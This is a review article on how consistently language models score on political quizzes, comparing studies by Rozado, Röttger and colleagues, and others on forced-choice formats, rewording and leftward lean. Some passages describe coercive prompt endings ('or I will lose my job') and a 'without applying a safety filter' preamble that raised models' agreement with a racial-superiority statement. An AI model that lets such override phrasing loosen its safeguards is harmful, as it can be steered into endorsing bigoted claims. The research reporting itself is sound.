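# Consistency of language models' answers across political quizzes

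## What political quizzes measure and how a language model takes one

A political quiz is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule that turns the answers into a political position, such as a point on a chart, a percentage or a named group. Since late 2022, researchers and journalists have given these quizzes to language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and reported the position each model received. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, published by Brookings, a policy institute in Washington, describes a 2025 test in which Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored clearly further to the right on one quiz than it had in an earlier round of testing. Another quiz classified Grok as an "establishment liberal".

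Researchers call any fixed set of questions with a scoring rule an instrument, and each question or statement in it an item. An instrument's verdict on a language model, and any disagreement between two instruments, depend partly on the quizzes and partly on what the model does when given an item.

### Why the reply depends on the prompt

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The model produces its reply to a quiz statement such as "The rich are too highly taxed" by this same calculation, not by looking up a separate list of opinions. The calculation uses everything in the prompt, including the statement, the sentence that introduces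 it, the answer options and their order. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, while at higher values the same prompt can produce different replies.

A model with only this training, called a base model, tends to continue a text and often fails to answer a question. Chat models get further training on sample conversations and, in many cases, on ratings of their replies. This gives them default ways of responding, which often include declining to take political sides. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) place the chat models they tested between a single stable persona and a program that can play any character. The models gave the same answer to some quiz statements however the researchers asked, but their replies to others looked more like draws from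 a range of opinions. Question wording also sways people, but far less in the researchers' judgement.

### The main instruments

All of these quizzes were written for people, and for quite different reasons.

| Instrument | Items | Answers on offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass Test | 62 | Four, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree"; no neutral | Two scores, each from -10 to +10 |
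| Pew Political Typology (2021 quiz) | 16, some in several parts | Seven either-or questions; the rest have three to five answers or a 0 to 100 rating, and a few of them a middle answer | One of nine groups |
| 8Values | 70 | Five, including neutral | Percentages on four axes |
| SapplyValues | 46 | Five, including neutral | Scores on three axes |
| World's Smallest Political Quiz | 10 | Agree, maybe, disagree | Two percentages |
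| Wahl-O-Mat (2021 federal election) | 38 | Agree, neutral, disagree | Percentage match with each party |

The political journalist Wayne Brittenden launched the Political Compass website in 2000. Its premise is that a single line from left to right hides a separate disagreement about personal freedom and authority, so the test places respondents on both an economic axis and a social axis. Negative numbers mean left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social axis. A typical statement is "The freer the market, the freer the people", and respondents with no view on it must still agree or disagree. Röttger and colleagues count only 14 of the 62 statements under the economy, and 18 under personal social values. A few statements, such as "Astrology accurately explains many things", have no obvious link to politics.

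Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, instead aims to sort the American public by values and not just by party, using a typology that goes back to a 1987 study. Its *Where do you fit in the political typology?*, the 2021 quiz that Brookings used, opens with a choice between a smaller government with fewer services and a bigger one with more. Anyone who picks the bigger government then has to say whether services should expand modestly or greatly. Other items include a neutral answer, such as that experts are neither better nor worse than other people at making policy. On one item, respondents rate Democrats and Republicans separately from 0 to 100. Pew Research Center wrote that the either-or questions in its 2014 edition should show how people's values fit together, "not how *strongly* they hold those views".

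Pew derived the nine groups from a survey of 10,221 US adults using cluster analysis, a statistical method that looks for sets of people with similar answers. Pew also used judgement, weighing at least ten algorithms, about 50 possible questions and solutions with six to eleven groups (Pew Research Center, 2021). The quiz places each person in the group whose typical answers are closest to their own and ignores how much they care about any one issue (Pew Research Center, *About the Political Typology*, 2026). A result therefore shows which part of the US public the answers most resemble. Establishment Liberals are in many ways as liberal as the group furthest to the left but much less convinced that the country needs sweeping change (Pew Research Center, *Beyond Red vs. Blue*, 2021). Pew replaced the whole scheme in June 2026 with new questions and groups, so no person or model taking the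 current quiz can be classed as an Establishment Liberal.

8Values is a free web quiz from 2017 that other developers have copied and modified many times. One item states that a balanced budget matters more than welfare for all citizens. Each answer raises or lowers the scores for some of eight values, which are grouped in opposing pairs such as equality and markets or liberty and authority. The site then divides each total by the highest possible total to get a percentage, according to NewValues, a modified version of the quiz. SapplyValues uses the 8Values interface with the questions from an older quiz, the Sapply political compass, according to a further offshoot, *Primo SapplyValues*. SapplyValues has separate axes for authority and cultural progressivism, while the Political Compass has a single social axis. One item in IDRlabs' *SapplyValues Political Test* is "Laws based on cultural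 values, rather than ethical ones, aren't justice."

These quizzes do not have a strong scientific basis. Röttger and colleagues note criticism of the Political Compass for bias and weak theory, and they consider the basis of many rival tests even more doubtful. They point out that IDRlabs, which publishes political quizzes, also offers a test that tells visitors which of seven Greek gods they resemble.

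Another family of quizzes is based on a chart that David Nolan, an American libertarian activist, drew in 1969, with economic freedom on one axis and personal freedom on the other. The World's Smallest Political Quiz has ten statements, including one that government should not censor speech, press, media or the internet. Agreeing with all ten gives the highest libertarian score. The Advocates for Self-Government, a libertarian group, distribute the quiz to win people over as well as to classify them. A critical commentary titled *World's Smallest Political Quiz* calls it "a persuasive tool, not a measurement instrument". The Nolan Test, a separate quiz, also gives an economic and a personal score.

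Voting advice applications are for voters facing an election. Kamoen and Holleman (2017), in *I don't get it*, define them as online tools that give voting advice based on answers to political attitude questions. The best-known German one is the Wahl-O-Mat, published by the Federal Agency for Civic Education. Its 2021 edition included the statement that a general speed limit should apply on all motorways. The parties respond to the same statements as the user, who then sees how closely each party matches. The Dutch Kieskompas instead uses answers to 30 statements to place the user on a chart among the parties. Both tools compare the user with the parties standing in one country at one election.

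### Giving a quiz to a model

A person taking the Political Compass Test on its website reads item 18, "The rich are too highly taxed", and clicks one of four buttons. To give the same item to a model, a researcher puts it in a prompt. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave eleven quizzes to 24 chat models. Each prompt contained an opening line, the item, the allowed answers and a closing line telling the model to choose one. For each item, a script picked one of 18 openings and one of 28 closings, so that no single phrasing could bias every answer in the same direction. Brookings used one of Rozado's pairs of opening and closing lines throughout, to make its results comparable with his.

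The prompt around a quiz can also change the quiz. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) told each model that it was answering a standardised survey for academic research and should reply only with a short code, such as SA for "strongly agree". On 8Values and SapplyValues, which have a neutral answer, they also told the model to use that answer only when it could not reasonably evaluate the statement. A model that follows this instruction will pick a side more often than the quiz itself requires.

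Researchers usually present each item in a fresh conversation, so the model answers item 18 without seeing the previous 17 items or its answers to them. A person who takes the quiz in one sitting can try to be consistent with earlier answers.

The model then replies with a plain "Disagree", a paragraph that leans one way, or a refusal. In Rozado's test, an average of 11% of chat models' replies were unusable. For GPT-4 it was 33%, mostly because of replies disclaiming any political preferences. Rozado's script tried each such item up to ten times. If every try failed, it left the item blank, or picked an answer at random on the three quizzes that do not accept blanks. It picked at random for 105 of 96,240 items. The Brookings researchers repeated their closing line up to five times. Most chatbots answered after one or two reminders, but Gemini kept refusing.

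Researchers can also determine a model's answer without a written reply. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) presents the four answers as lettered options and records the probability that the model assigns to each letter. The researchers did this with the options in both orders, averaged the probabilities and kept the most probable answer. This method always yields an answer, even where the model would have declined to give one in writing.

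Researchers still have to match a written reply to one of the quiz's allowed answers. A simple program can do this when the reply is a short code, but a paragraph requires judgement. Rozado used another language model, GPT-3.5, to match the replies and compared its decisions with his own. They agreed on 93% of 119 replies from chat models and 56% of replies from base models, many of which were incoherent.

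Because replies vary, researchers repeat the procedure and combine the results in different ways. Rozado ran each quiz ten times per model and averaged the final scores. Brookings asked each question three times, kept the most frequent answer and scored a single completed quiz. As its researchers acknowledge, this hides inconsistency, because a model that agrees twice and disagrees once is scored the same as one that agrees three times.

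The last step is scoring the answers. Sakhawat and colleagues submitted theirs to the quizzes' own web pages. The Political Compass does not publish its scoring weights, as *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) notes. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reconstructed them by sending the site a few hundred sets of answers.

### Reliability and convergent validity

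Suppose a gym tests fitness with a timed run and a count of push-ups. Reliability is how consistently a test gives the same result when it is repeated or slightly reworded, so the run has good reliability if a member's times on Monday and Wednesday nearly match. Convergent validity is how far different tests meant to measure the same thing agree, which here means whether the members who run fast also do many push-ups. A distance runner with weak arms would get steady results on each test, but do well on the run and badly on the push-ups. Both tests could still be working well, because "fitness" covers more than one ability.

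Grok's split result in the Brookings test raises a similar question. The two quizzes could place Grok in different spots even if each one gave the same result every time.

Reliability depends on what changes between runs. Rozado measured it with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a model's repeated scores divided by their mean. The median for chat models was 6.7%, which Rozado interprets as fairly small variation. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, however, cites Röttger and colleagues' experiments as evidence of low test-retest reliability. The results probably differ partly because of study design. Rozado mixed many phrasings within every run, so their effects would tend to cancel out. Röttger and colleagues used one phrasing for all 62 statements and then compared whole runs, so the full effect of a phrasing that tilts the answers would be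 visible.

### Three views of a score

Researchers interpret these scores in three main ways. Some take a score to show a real lean. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) justifies its use of the Political Compass by citing Rozado's finding that models lean the same way across quizzes. Röttger and colleagues attribute much of the score to the quiz format, because models answer differently when they don't have to choose from a list. Others see an answer as a response to the situation, so it can change with the language of the question or with who seems to be asking.

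## The view that models lean left on nearly every test

Soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Rozado gave it 15 political orientation tests, and 14 placed it left of centre. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues call this work foundational in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026). They also cite Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte, who gave ChatGPT 630 statements from voting advice applications in 2023 and found a pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation. Fujimoto and Takemoto re-examined the early reports that year and found a smaller lean in the same direction, according to *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025). Maxim Lott, a television producer, set up Tracking AI, a website that gives chatbots the Political Compass Test every day. He wrote there that, as of 2023, every major model was economically left-wing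 and relatively libertarian on social questions.

Rozado's 2024 study uses many models and many quizzes, which addresses the worries that ChatGPT could be a special case and that any one web quiz could be a poor measure.

### Twenty-four models on eleven quizzes

Rozado tested 24 chat models between December 2023 and January 2024. The models came from competing companies in several countries and included versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They completed 2,640 tests, including repeated runs. Rozado used eleven different tests because he accepts that critics can fault any single one.

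The table gives the average result on five of the quizzes. The last column shows the average's distance from the quiz's centre, divided by the standard deviation between models, so quizzes with different scales can be compared.

| Quiz and axis | Centre | Mean of 24 models | Direction | Distance in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass Test, economic | 0 | -3.69 | Left | 2.13 |
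| Political Compass Test, social | 0 | -4.19 | Libertarian | 2.57 |
| Political Spectrum Quiz, left to right | 0 | -3.19 | Left | 2.03 |
| Political Coordinates Test, left to right | 0 | -11.43 | Left | 1.07 |
| Eysenck Political Test, social democrat to conservative | 0 | -11.68 | Social democrat | 1.61 |
| World's Smallest Political Quiz, economic freedom | 50 | 33.25 | Less economic freedom | 1.05 |
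| World's Smallest Political Quiz, personal freedom | 50 | 70.79 | More personal freedom | 0.94 |

Quizzes that match people with parties gave similar results. On the US edition of iSideWith, the models agreed more with the Democrats and the Greens than with the Republicans and the Libertarians. On the UK edition, they agreed more with Labour, the Liberal Democrats and Sinn Féin than with the Conservatives and the Democratic Unionists. The Pew typology quiz also put most models left of centre. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's *POW* (2025) summarises the study as finding that 23 of 24 models were left of centre.

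The scores also held fairly steady between retakes. The median coefficient of variation across all models, including five base models, was 8.03%. For a model with an average score of -4, that is a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. Rozado uses this figure to question Röttger and colleagues' comparison of the quiz to a spinning arrow, since retakes gave similar results. He also repeated the experiment with a lower temperature and without a closing line telling the model to choose an answer. The chat models' scores barely changed, although the share of unusable replies rose to 20%.

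Two of Rozado's checks are evidence against the idea that the quizzes push every respondent to the left. When he filled in the quizzes with random answers, the scores came out close to the centre. He also fine-tuned GPT-3.5, training it further on chosen texts, to produce models with known politics. RightWingGPT learned from about 32,000 snippets of text, drawn from sources such as *National Review* and the books of Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell, along with right-leaning answers that GPT-3.5 had written. It moved to the right on the quizzes, which shows that they can give a right-wing result. LeftWingGPT, trained on left-leaning material, moved to the left. DepolarizingGPT, which Rozado trained to combine the two perspectives, ended up closer to the centre.

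The five base models also scored near the centre, and on most quizzes Rozado could hardly tell their results from those of random answering. Their scores may reflect more or less random answers, since 42% of their replies were unusable and many of the rest were incoherent. The results therefore do not establish that the lean appears only in later training, and Rozado calls this part of the study inconclusive.

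To avoid incoherent replies, Sakhawat and colleagues recorded which permitted answer each of two base models from Meta's Llama 3 family assigned the highest probability, then compared the results with those of the chat versions. Both base models were close to the centre on the Political Compass's economic axis, at -0.62 and -0.49. The smaller chat model was only slightly further left, at -0.99, while the larger one scored -4.24. On the social axis, both base models were already strongly libertarian, scoring below -4, and the chat versions were less so. Two models from one family are too few to establish where a lean comes from.

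### The exception in Rozado's results

The Nolan Test rated most of the same 24 models as moderate. Their average on the economic axis did not differ significantly from the centre. On the personal axis it was 57.35, about seven points from the centre towards more freedom, and Rozado describes that result as borderline.

This is odd because the models scored almost 17 points below the centre on economic freedom and 21 points above it on personal freedom on the World's Smallest Political Quiz, which has the same two axes. Since the axes are the same, the gap must come from the statements, the permitted answers or the scoring, but Rozado did not test which. He writes that the discrepancy calls for more research into the validity and reliability of political quizzes in general.

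The Nolan result is also hard to interpret because, as Rozado points out, a respondent can get a central score either by giving moderate answers throughout or by giving strong left-wing and strong right-wing answers that cancel out. Supporters of the view can fairly say that ten quizzes outweigh one, though this assumes that the ten do not share a flaw that the Nolan Test avoids.

### Repeat runs and rewording in newer models

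Sakhawat and colleagues tested 26 newer models, available in late 2025, on the Political Compass Test, SapplyValues and 8Values. Each model took each quiz ten times with an identical prompt. On the Political Compass, 25 of the 26 models landed in the libertarian-left quadrant (96.3%, according to the paper's abstract). The exception was Cohere's Command R, which scored -1.42 on the economic axis and +0.58 on the social axis. It is a weak exception, because its social score had a standard deviation of 0.78 across runs, which is larger than the score itself.

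The average scores on all three quizzes show more precisely what the models have in common.

| Number of the 26 models that scored on the side named | Political Compass Test | SapplyValues | 8Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economically left | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| Culturally progressive | No separate axis | 26 | 26 |
| Libertarian or pro-liberty | 25 | 5 | 23 |

The economic and cultural results are close to unanimous. Grok 4 was the only model to score on the economic right on SapplyValues and 8Values, and it was only just left of centre on the Political Compass, at -0.44. The evidence that models share a libertarian view of state power is weaker. On SapplyValues, 21 of the 26 models scored on the authoritarian side, though none by more than about two points. Similarly, the models in Rozado's older results showed no significant lean on the Political Spectrum Quiz's axis from authoritarian to libertarian.

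Repeating the quizzes made little difference to the scores. On the Political Compass's economic axis, four models received the same score in all ten runs, and the least consistent model had a standard deviation of 0.89 points.

Sakhawat and colleagues then tested the effect of rewording on seven more models. They ran each quiz once with each of ten opening lines, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "How do you feel about the following proposition". They used analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, to divide the differences between scores into a share due to the model and a share due to the opening line. On nearly every axis, the model accounted for more than 90% of the differences and the opening line for less than 2%. The one clear exception was SapplyValues' authority axis, where the model accounted for only 73%. The opening line accounted for about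 1% there, so most of the remainder came from something else.

These percentages depend on how far apart the models are. The seven included Grok 4.1 Fast, at +3.03 on the Political Compass's economic axis, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at -6.31. With a gap that wide, even a sizeable effect of wording would look small as a percentage. The scores are better evidence. Changing the opening line produced standard deviations of between 0.12 and 0.40 points on that axis, and six models always stayed left of centre while Grok 4.1 Fast always stayed right.

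The test covered only mild rewording. The quiz statements and the instruction to reply with a single code stayed the same. Sakhawat and colleagues kept the original statements because they thought an altered quiz would need validating again.

### Survey questions, party positions and real votes

Studies that take their questions from more reputable sources than free web quizzes also tend to find a left lean, though a less uniform one.

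*Beyond Partisan Leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 43 models from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East on questions from established US opinion surveys. The *Journal of Information Technology & Politics* published the study in 2026, but the models date from April 2023 to September 2024. To measure partisan lean, the researchers used questions on immigration, abortion, the presidential election and which party handles various issues better. They asked each question ten times and shuffled the answer options.

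Their score starts with the number of pro-Democratic answers minus the number of pro-Republican ones, divided by the total. It runs from -1 (all Republican) to +1 (all Democratic). They then shrink it according to how inconsistent the answers are:

weighted score = raw score × (1 − entropy / log₂ 3)

Entropy measures how evenly the answers spread over the three categories of Democratic, Republican and neutral. It ranges from zero, when every answer falls in one category, to log₂ 3 (about 1.58), when the answers divide equally. A model that gives eight Democratic answers and two Republican ones has a raw score of 0.6 and an entropy of 0.72, so its weighted score is 0.33. Peng and colleagues class scores from 0 to 0.4 as centre-left and anything higher as left-leaning. The weighting therefore makes an inconsistent model look more moderate than it would on its raw score.

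Of the 41 models with enough valid answers to score, 19 (46%) were centre-left, 10 (24%) left-leaning and 12 (29%) centre-right. None scored below -0.4, the threshold for a strong lean to the right, and the average was 0.23. These results support a general leftward tendency, but not the stronger claim that practically every model leans left. Among the US models, centre-right was the largest group, with seven models against six centre-left and three left-leaning. The models gave valid answers only 66% of the time on average, and closed commercial models answered less often than open ones. The scores may therefore miss some of the answers the best-known chatbots would give.

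*Large Means Left* (2025) used Germany's Wahl-O-Mat quiz to compare models with the parties in the Bundestag. All the models leaned left, and the larger ones leaned further. Peng and colleagues found no such link with size, so the link may depend on the models or the questions.

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models vote on matters that real parliaments had decided, instead of taking a quiz, and compared their votes with the parties' records. The models came out left-leaning or centrist, with a negative bias towards right-wing conservative parties. This matters for the argument because the questions were not chosen by the writers of a web quiz.

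People who read the models' answers also notice a lean. *Measuring Perceived Slant* collected 180,126 judgements in which people compared two models' replies to political prompts. Respondents, even Democrats, saw nearly all the leading models as left-leaning.

### Scores of current models

The left lean has persisted through several generations of language models, though models change quickly and a result from early 2024 is little evidence by itself about the chatbots of late 2026. In a 2025 update using four quizzes, Rozado found that the newest models were still left of centre, with Grok 3 closest to the centre on average. The others, according to the Bangkok Post, were Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick.

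Bućan and colleagues tested seven models in May 2026 on a 70-item quiz. They mainly studied how far instructions can move a model, but they also recorded each model's position without any political instructions. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3.6 Max Preview all started on the economic left and the progressive side of the social axis. Grok 4.3 was also progressive, but slightly right of centre on economics. The quiz has a neutral option, which the models chose at very different rates, from 6% of answers for Gemini to 82% for Qwen. Qwen's lean therefore comes from the remaining 18% of its answers.

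*Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники*, a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026), describes how Unslop.run, a small laboratory that builds tools for detecting AI-written text, gave the Political Compass Test to 16 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Each model took the standard test 30 times, then another 30 times with the statements reversed, so that "the rich are too highly taxed" became a claim that their taxes are not high enough. The laboratory also tried shuffling the items.

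Fifteen of the 16 models stayed well inside the libertarian-left quadrant throughout. Repeated scores varied by 0.2 to 1.2 points. Reversing the statements tests for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a statement says. A model that agreed with everything would have changed sides, but these models did not. The sixteenth, Grok 4.5, gave free-market answers in about half of its runs and left-wing economic answers in the other half. The experimenter, who goes by Viktor, warned that the test was not fully rigorous.

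Grok is thus the recurring exception, and it can differ widely from other models outside the quizzes. In October 2026, researchers at the design studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US midterm races. Grok picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT picked the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). A left lean is common among current models, but developers can evidently release a model without one.

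### Direction, size and cause

The most defensible version of this view is that most chat models score left of centre on most quizzes, chiefly on economics and culture, and do so again when someone repeats the quiz. Their exact positions can still differ, even between models from the same company. On the Political Compass's economic axis, Sakhawat and colleagues found average scores of -2.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, -5.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and -6.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

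The prompt can also greatly change the size of the lean without changing its direction. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that in June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots and found that most leaned left. The newspaper's prompt limited answers to 30 words. In its test, GPT-5.5 presented only the left-wing argument in 80% of cases. The essay *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* describes a rerun in which this fell to 62% without the word limit, 34% without any of the newspaper's instructions, and 16% when questions about fringe positions were also removed. But when language models rescored the answers for their overall leaning, 67% of GPT-5.5's were still at least somewhat left of centre, most of them only moderately.

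The political centre differs between countries. On Swedish issues, Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) places most models near the middle of the country's parties.

Models could lean left without anyone having intended it, and Rozado says his results are not evidence of intent. He suggests that the lean could be a side effect of the instructions given to the people who rate a model's replies, or of cultural norms that the model extends from everyday matters to politics. The essay on the Washington Post test adds another possible cause, the habit of deferring to expert consensus, which can sound left-wing in the United States on subjects such as climate change and vaccines. It also cites a 2024 experiment by Fulay and colleagues, in which training for truthfulness alone tended to produce a modest left lean in reward models,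 the programs that score a chatbot's replies during training.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* argues that the number of papers reporting a left lean is convincing evidence that it exists. The number alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the papers use the same Political Compass statements and would share any fault in them. The surveys, party comparisons and parliamentary votes add more because they use different questions. The models may not be independent of one another either. Rozado suggests that other developers may have trained their chatbots partly on text written by ChatGPT and so passed on its lean, although he doubts that this could explain the lean in all 24 models. To the extent that this happened, the 24 similar scores would reflect a common source and be weaker evidence than 24 independent ones.

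## The view that the answer format produces much of the score

Most studies that report a left lean give the model fixed answers and require it to pick one. Critics think this procedure accounts for much of the score, because a model that would normally decline to take sides states a political position only after the researcher rejects its first reply.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an early version of this argument in August 2023, in response to a widely reported paper on ChatGPT's politics. According to Willison's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, they found that models were far more likely to give an unbiased answer when asked an open-ended question than when choosing from the Political Compass's four options. They also noticed that the paper had tested an older model instead of ChatGPT. Röttger and colleagues then examined the format by changing one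 part of the procedure at a time.

### Forced choice in the early studies

In a literature search in February 2024, Röttger and colleagues found 12 papers that had given the Political Compass Test to a language model. Ten of these used prompts meant to make the model choose one of the four answers. One team wrote that its prompt gave the model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases". The other two papers let models write freely and used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to label each reply as agreeing or disagreeing.

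The 12 papers largely repeat one kind of measurement on one family of models. All of them tested some version of GPT-3.5, only five tested any other model, and only three changed the prompt rather than rerunning the same one. In one of those three, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte's 2023 study, negating the statements moved GPT-3.5's score much closer to the centre, though it stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant.

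### Replies without an instruction to choose

In their first experiment, Röttger and colleagues gave ten models all 62 statements with the four answers, but did not tell them to pick one. They counted a reply as valid only if it chose a single answer. They then added four increasingly forceful endings to the prompt. The mildest told the model to answer only with the label, and the next said it had to pick one of the four options. The third added "or I will lose my job", and the last said the user's grandmother would die as well.

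| Model | Valid replies without forcing | Effect of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (two versions) | 0% | Few or no valid replies under any ending |
| GPT-3.5 (two versions) | 0% and 1.6% | At least 80.6% valid |
| Zephyr 7B | 0% | Worked best with the mildest ending |
| Llama 2 chat (three sizes) | 6.5% to 45.2% | Worked with plain instructions, failed with threats |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 71.0% | Worked best with the mildest ending |
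| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 75.8% | 100% valid under every ending |

Two of the researchers also read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, but only six were outright refusals. The model gave arguments for both sides in 63 replies and for one side in 22, so most of the replies that the quiz could not score still discussed the statement.

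Röttger and colleagues conclude that researchers should not judge a model by the side it picks under pressure if it would not pick a side by default. This is a good argument against treating a forced answer as the model's usual behaviour. A forced answer still shows which side the model picks when someone insists, and some users ask for a one-word answer, but this is a narrower question than the one most of the papers set out to study.

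Forcing also affects which models a researcher can study. GPT-4 gave too few valid replies to be scored, so Röttger and colleagues ran their remaining experiments on the two models that complied most, Mistral 7B v0.1 and the newer version of GPT-3.5. Their best-known results come from these two models, which are now far behind current ones.

### Ten ways of asking for an opinion

In the next experiment, the researchers changed only the opening question and kept the statements, the four answers and the "lose my job" ending. They wrote ten paraphrases of the question and scored a complete quiz for each. One paraphrase, for example, asked for the model's opinion on the proposition, and another asked for its view.

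When told to state its opinion, GPT-3.5 scored -3.2 on the economic axis and -4.4 on the social axis. When asked how it perceived the statements, it scored -1.5 and -1.9, about three points away on the chart. Mistral moved almost as far, from (-3.6, -5.2) when asked for its perspective to (-6.0, -3.5) when asked how it perceived the statements. Both shifts are larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the Political Compass website's chart for the 2020 election.

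With the phrasing that used the word "perceive", GPT-3.5's economic score was more central, but Mistral's was more left-wing. Researchers therefore cannot correct for a phrasing by measuring how it shifts one model's score and subtracting that shift from the scores of others.

The paraphrases also produced contradictory answers to the same statement. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its thoughts, but disagreed when asked for its view. Across the ten phrasings, its answers switched between agreement and disagreement on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral's did on 14. Because Mistral's answers stayed on the same side for the other 48 statements, Röttger and colleagues describe the instability as substantial but concentrated in part of the quiz.

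### Free text in place of the four answers

In the last experiment, the models wrote free text in response to ten prompts describing situations such as writing a post about the proposition for a new personal blog, or speaking on a podcast. GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. Its labels matched those of human readers in 99% of a sample of Mistral's texts and 100% of a sample of GPT-3.5's.

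GPT-3.5 agreed with 19 statements under most of the multiple-choice prompts but disagreed with them under most of the free-text prompts. Mistral did the same with 23 statements. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement. On the economic axis, about two thirds of GPT-3.5's changes and 70% of Mistral's went from left to right. On the social axis, 85% of GPT-3.5's changes and 69% of Mistral's went from authoritarian to libertarian.

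A change of format could produce this one-way pattern without any change in political leaning. If a model tends to agree when it picks from a list, or to disagree when it writes an essay, the direction its score moves will depend on how the statements are worded. Human readers labelled 79% of the sampled free texts as disagreeing, which fits the second possibility. The shift towards libertarian answers could then occur simply because many of the affected statements express authoritarian opinions.

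The researchers also told the models to clearly agree or disagree, so that the two formats would be comparable. The free-text results therefore show the effect of removing the answer list, but not what the models would write if they could stay neutral. GPT-3.5 still contradicted itself between prompts on 13 statements, and Mistral did so on 10.

### Rozado's reply

Rozado answers the comparison with a spinning arrow by arguing that the results point in a similar direction across models, quizzes and retakes. Röttger and colleagues' own results support him on this point, since both models they tested stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant under all ten paraphrases.

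One side is describing the direction of a score and the other its size. GPT-3.5's economic score more than doubled between two phrasings but was negative, meaning left of centre, both times. This change doesn't undermine the claim that the model scores left of centre, but it does undermine a claim that the model is two points further left than a rival, unless the researchers tested both models with many phrasings.

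Rozado mixed phrasings within each run, which can average out much of their effect on the score. As a rough calculation, suppose that using one phrasing for a whole quiz shifts the economic score by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point. With a new phrasing for each of 18 equally weighted economic statements, the standard deviation falls to 1/√18, or about 0.24 points. The small variation Rozado found between retakes is therefore compatible with large effects from single phrasings.

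A similar calculation shows how strongly the small share that Sakhawat and colleagues found for opening lines depends on the gaps between their models:

share due to wording = wording variance / (wording variance + variance between models)

If changes in wording shift a model's score with a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the models differ from one another with a standard deviation of 3 points, wording accounts for 0.25 / 9.25, or about 3%, of the variance in scores. If the models also differ by only 0.5 points, wording accounts for 50%, although its effect on each model's score is the same.

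Rozado concedes that the concern about making models choose from fixed answers is "more valid" than the concern about variability, and he recommends studying longer, open-ended replies. The agreement between his eleven quizzes cannot show whether the answer format produces much of the score, because all of them offer fixed answers.

In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) had 20 chat models write thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures. He compared the vocabulary of these texts with two-word phrases that either Democrats or Republicans in the US Congress use much more often than the other party. He then had GPT-4o mini label the recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and rate how positive the comments were about 290 public figures. Every model's vocabulary was closer to the Democrats', and every model's recommendations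 were mostly left-leaning. The models were also generally more positive about figures on the left.

This is good evidence that the lean does not come only from the answer list. It isn't conclusive, because two of the three methods rely on another chat model's judgement. The vocabulary method avoids this, but Rozado notes that phrases typical of Democrats, such as "health insurance", may be more common in everyday language. He checked the method on a million articles from 48 news outlets, and the results correlated at 0.80 with independent ratings of the outlets' politics.

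### Three hundred prompts per model

*Navigating the digital spectrum* reports a much larger test of prompt effects, on eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. The researchers varied the language, the introduction, the wording of the instruction, the labels and order of the answers, and whether the statement or the answers came first. There were too many combinations to test them all, so they drew 300 for each condition by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a limited sample evenly over the settings of every factor. They repeated this at three levels of numerical precision, since people often run compressed versions of open models.

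This part of the study used answer probabilities instead of written replies to compute an average score, with a reconstruction of the quiz's scoring rule. This removes the randomness of picking a token, leaving the effect of the prompt and the model's own uncertainty between answers.

Language was among the strongest influences, often moving a score by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. The wording of the instruction also mattered more than the order of the answers or the model's numerical precision. The choice of answer labels, such as capital letters or numbers, had a detectable effect on most models, but not on the social score of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. With thousands of prompts per model, even tiny effects are statistically detectable, so an effect's size is more informative than its significance. Shifts of less than a point are small compared with the three-point shifts in the earlier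 paraphrase test, but they could easily change which of two similar models ranks higher.

An introduction that asked the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" had a far larger effect. When the models wrote a reply before choosing an answer, this wording moved all 12 combinations of model and mode towards the authoritarian side, by 0.6 to 3.1 points. Agreement with a statement about racial superiority rose by an average of 1.3 steps on the four-step answer scale. The researchers suggest that the models became more willing to go along with any statement they were given. A reminder that the task was a political test moved most runs only slightly towards the centre.

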